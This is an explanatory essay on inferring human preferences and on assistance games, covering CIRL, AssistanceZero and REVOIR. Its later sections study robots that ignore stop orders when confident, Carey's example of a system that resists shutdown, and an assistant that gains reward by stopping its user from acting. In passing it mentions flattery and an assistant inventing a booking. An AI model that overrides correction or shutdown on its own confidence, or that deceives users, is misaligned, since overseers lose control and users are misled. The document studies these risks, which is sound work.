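Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when a simulated person chose reliably, but less informative when the person was erratic, because a well-chosen comparison rules out many uninformative responses. In their user study, fitting β separately for each kind of feedback helped most when the agent could choose which kind to request. With β = 1 for every kind, the agent can waste questions on demonstrations that the person is bad at giving.

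Combining evidence fails when the same bias affects all of it. In Cheng and colleagues' study, for example, flattery raised both people's ratings and their intention to return, so a developer who treated the two as independent evidence would have counted the same bias twice.

Asking people what they want doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem either, because answering a question is also behaviour. The man with the alarm clock might say that he wants to get up at six, but someone who wanted to stay in bed and always said the opposite of what he wanted would give the same answer. Taking people at their word is usually reasonable, but it is another normative assumption.

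### Relying on shared human judgement

If people share many assumptions about each other's motives, a developer could try to build those assumptions into the agent. A language model has presumably learned many of them from human writing. It could probably recognise that someone who repeatedly sets an alarm and sleeps through it may want help, without a researcher having to write a formula for temptation.

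This should work best where almost everyone agrees, for example that a person who trips on the stairs did not want to fall. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people often disagree in less obvious cases. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In experiments on a puzzle about risky choices, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their own values.

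An agent that relies on shared judgement therefore adopts somebody's view of what counts as a mistake. Suppose a person spends every evening playing video games and says they should exercise more. One observer will think the person has a weakness to overcome, while another will think they enjoy games and feel obliged to apologise for it.

### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences represent human values poorly and that AI systems should not aim to satisfy them.

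One objection is that a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. Two people may both choose plan A over plan B, one because it is fairer and the other because it is cheaper. An agent given only the ranking cannot predict what each person will want when a cheap but unfair plan is available.

They also argue that some values cannot be compared on a single scale. Someone might be unable to choose between a job near their ageing parents and a more interesting one abroad. If the jobs were exactly equal in value, a raise of £100 a year for one of them should make the person choose it. It usually doesn't, which suggests that the person has no common scale for the two jobs, although a reward function has to assign each a number.

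Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. We already judge human professionals this way. A good teacher corrects a pupil's mistakes whether or not the pupil enjoys it, and a good financial adviser does not recommend funds to earn a commission.

This would help with several of the failures described earlier. An assistant required to give competent advice would correct the angry resignation letter instead of praising it, and a rule against false statements would stop a booking assistant from inventing a reservation.

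The proposal seems less able to replace preferences altogether. An assistant that helps someone furnish a house still has to find out whether they want an oak table or a pine one, and may have only a few imperfect choices to go on. The people who negotiate the standards also have to say what they want, and their statements can be as short-sighted or open to influence as any other choice. They may also disagree about who should take part.

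The proposal therefore seems more convincing as a limit on inferring preferences than as a replacement for it. If an assistant's role already forbids it to deceive or endanger people, a wrong guess about someone's preferences is more likely to disappoint them than to seriously injure them.

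## An assistant that is unsure of its user's goal

Any method of inferring preferences can be wrong, and the harm depends on what the agent does next. If it acts on its best guess, it may give people something they never wanted. An agent that keeps track of its uncertainty can instead ask, wait for more evidence, or start with the part of the job that would be useful whatever the person wants. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of this kind of help.

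### A shared reward that only one player can see

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues define a game for two players, a person and a robot. The person has a goal, θ, which the robot cannot see, although it knows how likely each possible goal is. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and after each step both receive the same reward:

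R(s, person's action, robot's action; θ)

With ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning might wrongly adopt that person's reward function as its own and start making coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot always maximises the person's reward, so what it learns about coffee only helps it get coffee to the person.

The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

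Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is worth 1.02, but the robot would conclude that the person mainly wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Teaching in this way gives a higher total whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

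In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a demonstrator who just did the task well with one who also tried to teach the robot. The robot learned significantly more from the teacher, who visited several rewarding places instead of going straight to the best one and staying there.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a user tells an assistant to delete "the old draft", and there are two drafts. The assistant thinks the user means the first one with probability p, which is at least 50%. Deleting the wrong draft costs the user M, and answering a question costs c. Then

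expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × M

expected cost of asking = c

and the assistant should ask if p < 1 − c/M.

If a wrong deletion means 60 minutes of rewriting and a question takes one minute to answer, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 98.3% sure. If the user can restore a deleted file in two minutes, the threshold drops to 50%. The assistant should then delete without asking, because it is always at least 50% sure which of the two drafts to delete.

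Users also misread questions. If their answers are right with probability q, the threshold becomes q − c/M. If q is 95%, an assistant that is 94% sure should delete the file without asking, even though a mistake would waste an hour, because the user's answer would be only slightly more reliable than its own guess.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

Researchers could previously solve assistance games only in small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a much larger world in Minecraft, a block-building video game. The person sees a transparent plan of a house, but the assistant does not. The building area measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans.

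At each step, both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. An action that brings the building closer to the plan earns 1, and one that takes it further away earns −1. The assistant cannot ask questions, so it has to work out the plan from what the person builds. For example, when the person lays the first row of a wall, they build part of the house and also show the assistant where the rest of the wall should go.

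Suppose the assistant thinks there is a probability p that a spot should contain a plank, and that otherwise the spot should be empty. Placing a plank there earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it is worth doing when p is above 50%. This threshold is low because a single action can undo the mistake. The game is therefore a good test of how well an assistant infers goals, but a weak test of its caution.

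The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version built about 7% of the house, partly because the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this change could be dangerous, since such an assistant can gain reward by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

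Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero needs to know what each move leads to and what it earns. In an assistance game, the next state also depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs:

- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks,
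- how much reward the players can expect from now on,
- how likely each type of block is at every position in the finished house,
- how likely the person is to take each possible action next.

To choose an action, the program runs many short simulations. In each one, it picks a promising action for the assistant, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities and computes the resulting building. It scores the step by averaging the reward over the possible plans, then continues from there. An action that suits most of the likely plans scores well, so the assistant can dig out a foundation before it has any information about the roof.

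During training, the program has access to the true plan and to what the simulated person did, so it can correct both predictions. It also trains the network to choose the actions that the search favoured. The finished assistant did just as well without search, which suggests the search mattered mainly for training.

### Choosing a simulated builder

All this training required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games in which five people built houses, half of them alone and half with an experienced player who helped without seeing the plan. They then compared eight human models:

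- Two used reinforcement learning to build as well as possible. They predicted human actions badly and finished practically every house within ten minutes, when people had completed 80%.
- Three were behaviour clones like those in the cooking game. They predicted people's actions best, but small errors piled up, and the clone trained on all the recordings had completed only 41% after ten minutes.
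- Three used *piKL*, which starts from a clone's predictions and searches for actions that also earn a high reward. The one based on all the recordings had completed 75% after ten minutes and 91% after 20, compared with 80% and 95% for people.

The researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall and the reward-maximising models the worst. One of the reward-maximising models approximates Boltzmann rationality, so assuming Boltzmann rationality was again a poor substitute for data about people.

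AssistanceZero still trains on simulated people. Going by the paper's settings, the assistant practised for about 8 million time steps, and the only real human behaviour used to build the simulation came from those 18 games. The simulated builder also plans as if the assistant will do nothing. It may have learned some cooperative habits from the recordings, but it does not plan its actions to teach the assistant, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider such teaching a central part of the game.

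### Comparison with imitation and with a human helper

Laidlaw and colleagues also built two assistants that learned by imitation. For the first, they used a clone to generate 10,000 games, hid the plans, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's. For the second, they trained this network further to copy the experienced human helper. The table shows each assistant's results with a simulated person. The builder is a clone in the upper rows and the chosen piKL model in the lower rows.

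| Builder | Assistant | House completed | Builder's block actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Clone | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Clone | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| piKL | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| piKL | Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| piKL | Copies the human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

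AssistanceZero easily outperformed the copying assistant, but the comparison was uneven. The copying assistant learned from recordings of only nine games with the human helper, whereas AssistanceZero had millions of practice steps and feedback based on the true plan. Companies that train chat assistants have far more examples for them to copy.

The researchers present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not test RLHF. They explain that individual actions in this game, such as a step to the left, would be hard to judge. It is therefore still unknown whether assistance games would produce better assistants than RLHF.

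Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the copying assistant and with an expert human player, in varied order. They did not know which helper they had. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1, the copying assistant's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided).

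Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had placed several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two, it often removed the others. This is encouraging evidence that a useful human model can be built from a modest amount of real play. But the participants worked from a fixed plan that came from the same collection of houses as the training plans. Nobody tested what the assistant does when someone wants to build a bridge, or changes their mind halfway through.

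### Asking in words

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the same approach could train chat assistants. The actions would be messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that falsely claimed to have booked a ticket would then score badly even if the simulated user accepted the claim. Developers would still need a realistic simulated user and a judge that the assistant cannot fool.

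*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language without training a model. Its method, *REVOIR*, has a language model suggest several things the user might mean and rate how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts possible questions and simulates the user's answers. As in the earlier work on image requests, each question is valued by the improvement it is expected to bring. The assistant asks a question only if this value exceeds the penalty for asking.

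REVOIR was tested on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. When it had examples of other users to refer to, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about one fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked, so part of its advantage probably comes from how it uses the answers.

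In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, the user could sometimes correct a wrong answer. When corrections were allowed, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, counting the corrections. None of the other methods adapted this way. As with the restorable file, acting and fixing any mistake takes less effort than asking first. Ordinary reasoning models did not seem to take this into account, and asked less when they had more time to think.

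The users in these tests were language models too. People who checked the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer agreed with 72 of 89. REVOIR also performed reasonably well when the simulated user was inattentive, but the researchers call testing with real users an important next step.

### Confidence in the wrong goal

The main objection to assistance games is that an agent defers to people only while it is unsure. Suppose a robot has a plan that is worth 10 to its owner with probability p and −10 otherwise. The owner can stop the plan, and judges it correctly 95% of the time. The robot expects to earn

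20p − 10 by going ahead regardless

10p − 0.5 by letting the owner decide

If p is 60%, acting on its own judgement is worth 2 on average and letting the owner decide is worth 5.5, so the robot should let the owner decide. The two options are equal when p is 95%. Above that, the robot is surer of its own judgement than of its owner's, and it does better on average by ignoring an order to stop.

A robot can use its uncertainty about its user's goal to decide when to obey, which is desirable if it is right about how sure it should be. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not if a child switches on manual driving by accident. They prove that a robot with a correct model of its owner does at least as well on average as one that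 obeys every order, and better if the owner sometimes makes mistakes.

A robot with a wrong model can become confident too easily. The agent that watched Clara, the short-sighted walker, was far more than 95% sure of a false conclusion after two observations. The damage can be worse when the model leaves out something that matters to the person. Suppose a car's model includes only travel time, and three routes take 20, 30 and 40 minutes. The owner orders the 30-minute route because it is free of ice. Someone who wanted a short trip would choose the 20-minute route, and someone who enjoyed driving would choose the 40-minute one. No preference about travel time makes the 30-minute route the best choice, so the car treats the order as a mistake and takes another route.

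Milli and colleagues simulated this problem by removing features from the robot's model. The robot then obeyed less often than it should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a person can be unable to correct a robot even in a tiny game. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, shape A requires the next block to go beside the stack, while shape B allows it to go beside or on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. If its initial belief in A is b, then after the person places a block beside the stack, that belief becomes

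b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

The ½ is the probability that someone building B would make this move. If b is 25%, the result is only 40%, so the robot still completes B. Placing the block on top also leads the robot to complete B. If the robot starts more than two thirds sure of B, a person who wants A has no move that will prevent the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot should read each move as a deliberate signal. A person who wanted B could have shown this by placing the block on top, so the robot concludes that a block beside the stack means A. This makes the robot much easier to correct, but it replaces one assumption about people with another. Someone who wants B and casually places the block at the side may now get A.

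Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an error in the reward function can be harder to correct. In his example, a system can do a safe job worth 1 or a risky job worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two values are equally likely. The risky job is therefore worth either 2 or −50.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a programmer has accidentally typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty system then values the risky job at either 2 or 54, so it always prefers that job to the safe one. The person can order the safe job or tell the system to shut down, but either order changes only what the system believes about θ, and the system prefers the risky job whatever θ is. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in the other cases.

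Carey then makes the system shut down whenever the person tells it to, whatever it has calculated. The person can order the safe job and shut the system down if it starts the risky one. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. The problem returns if the system can find a way around the shutdown button. Giving it a large reward for shutting down does not help, because a working system would then shut itself down too.

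### Wide uncertainty and a test for misfit

Supporters of assistance games reply that the agent should start with a broader model and check whether it fits. When Milli and colleagues gave their simulated robot extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than necessary but eventually did as well as possible. If the car's model had included ice, the car could have explained its owner's order and followed it.

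They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. After each order, the robot infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If it picks the preferences that best explain the order, the two actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

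This reply works well against errors that show up often. But if ice affects only 5% of trips, there is a 60% chance that none of the first ten trips will be icy, in which case the car will pass the test with its faulty model. A longer trial would help with ice, but not with a danger that comes up once a year.

Some errors would go undetected however long a test ran. Carey imagines a system that cannot tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. During the test, the person always chooses the good one, and the system, which treats the two as a single action, predicts that choice correctly. When the test ends, the system carries out the bad one every time. If the good action were shutting down, the system would permanently ignore instructions to shut down.

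Broad uncertainty also has a practical limit. Carey points out that an agent would have to be unsure about everything that could matter, and no computer can reason about all possible worlds and values. REVOIR has a similar weakness because it considers only the few intentions its language model generates. If the right one is missing, REVOIR may assign high confidence to the wrong ones.

The reply therefore reduces the danger but does not remove it. Milli and colleagues themselves conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. Carey wants a small, separately checked shutdown mechanism that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. The system should also have no incentive to avoid it. He thinks this is feasible but does not show how to build it.

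For everyday assistants, a fixed rule can do part of this job. The assistant in the earlier example could always ask before permanently deleting a file, however confident it is. If it is 99.9% sure on average but actually wrong 5% of the time, asking takes one minute of the user's time per deletion and saves three minutes on average.
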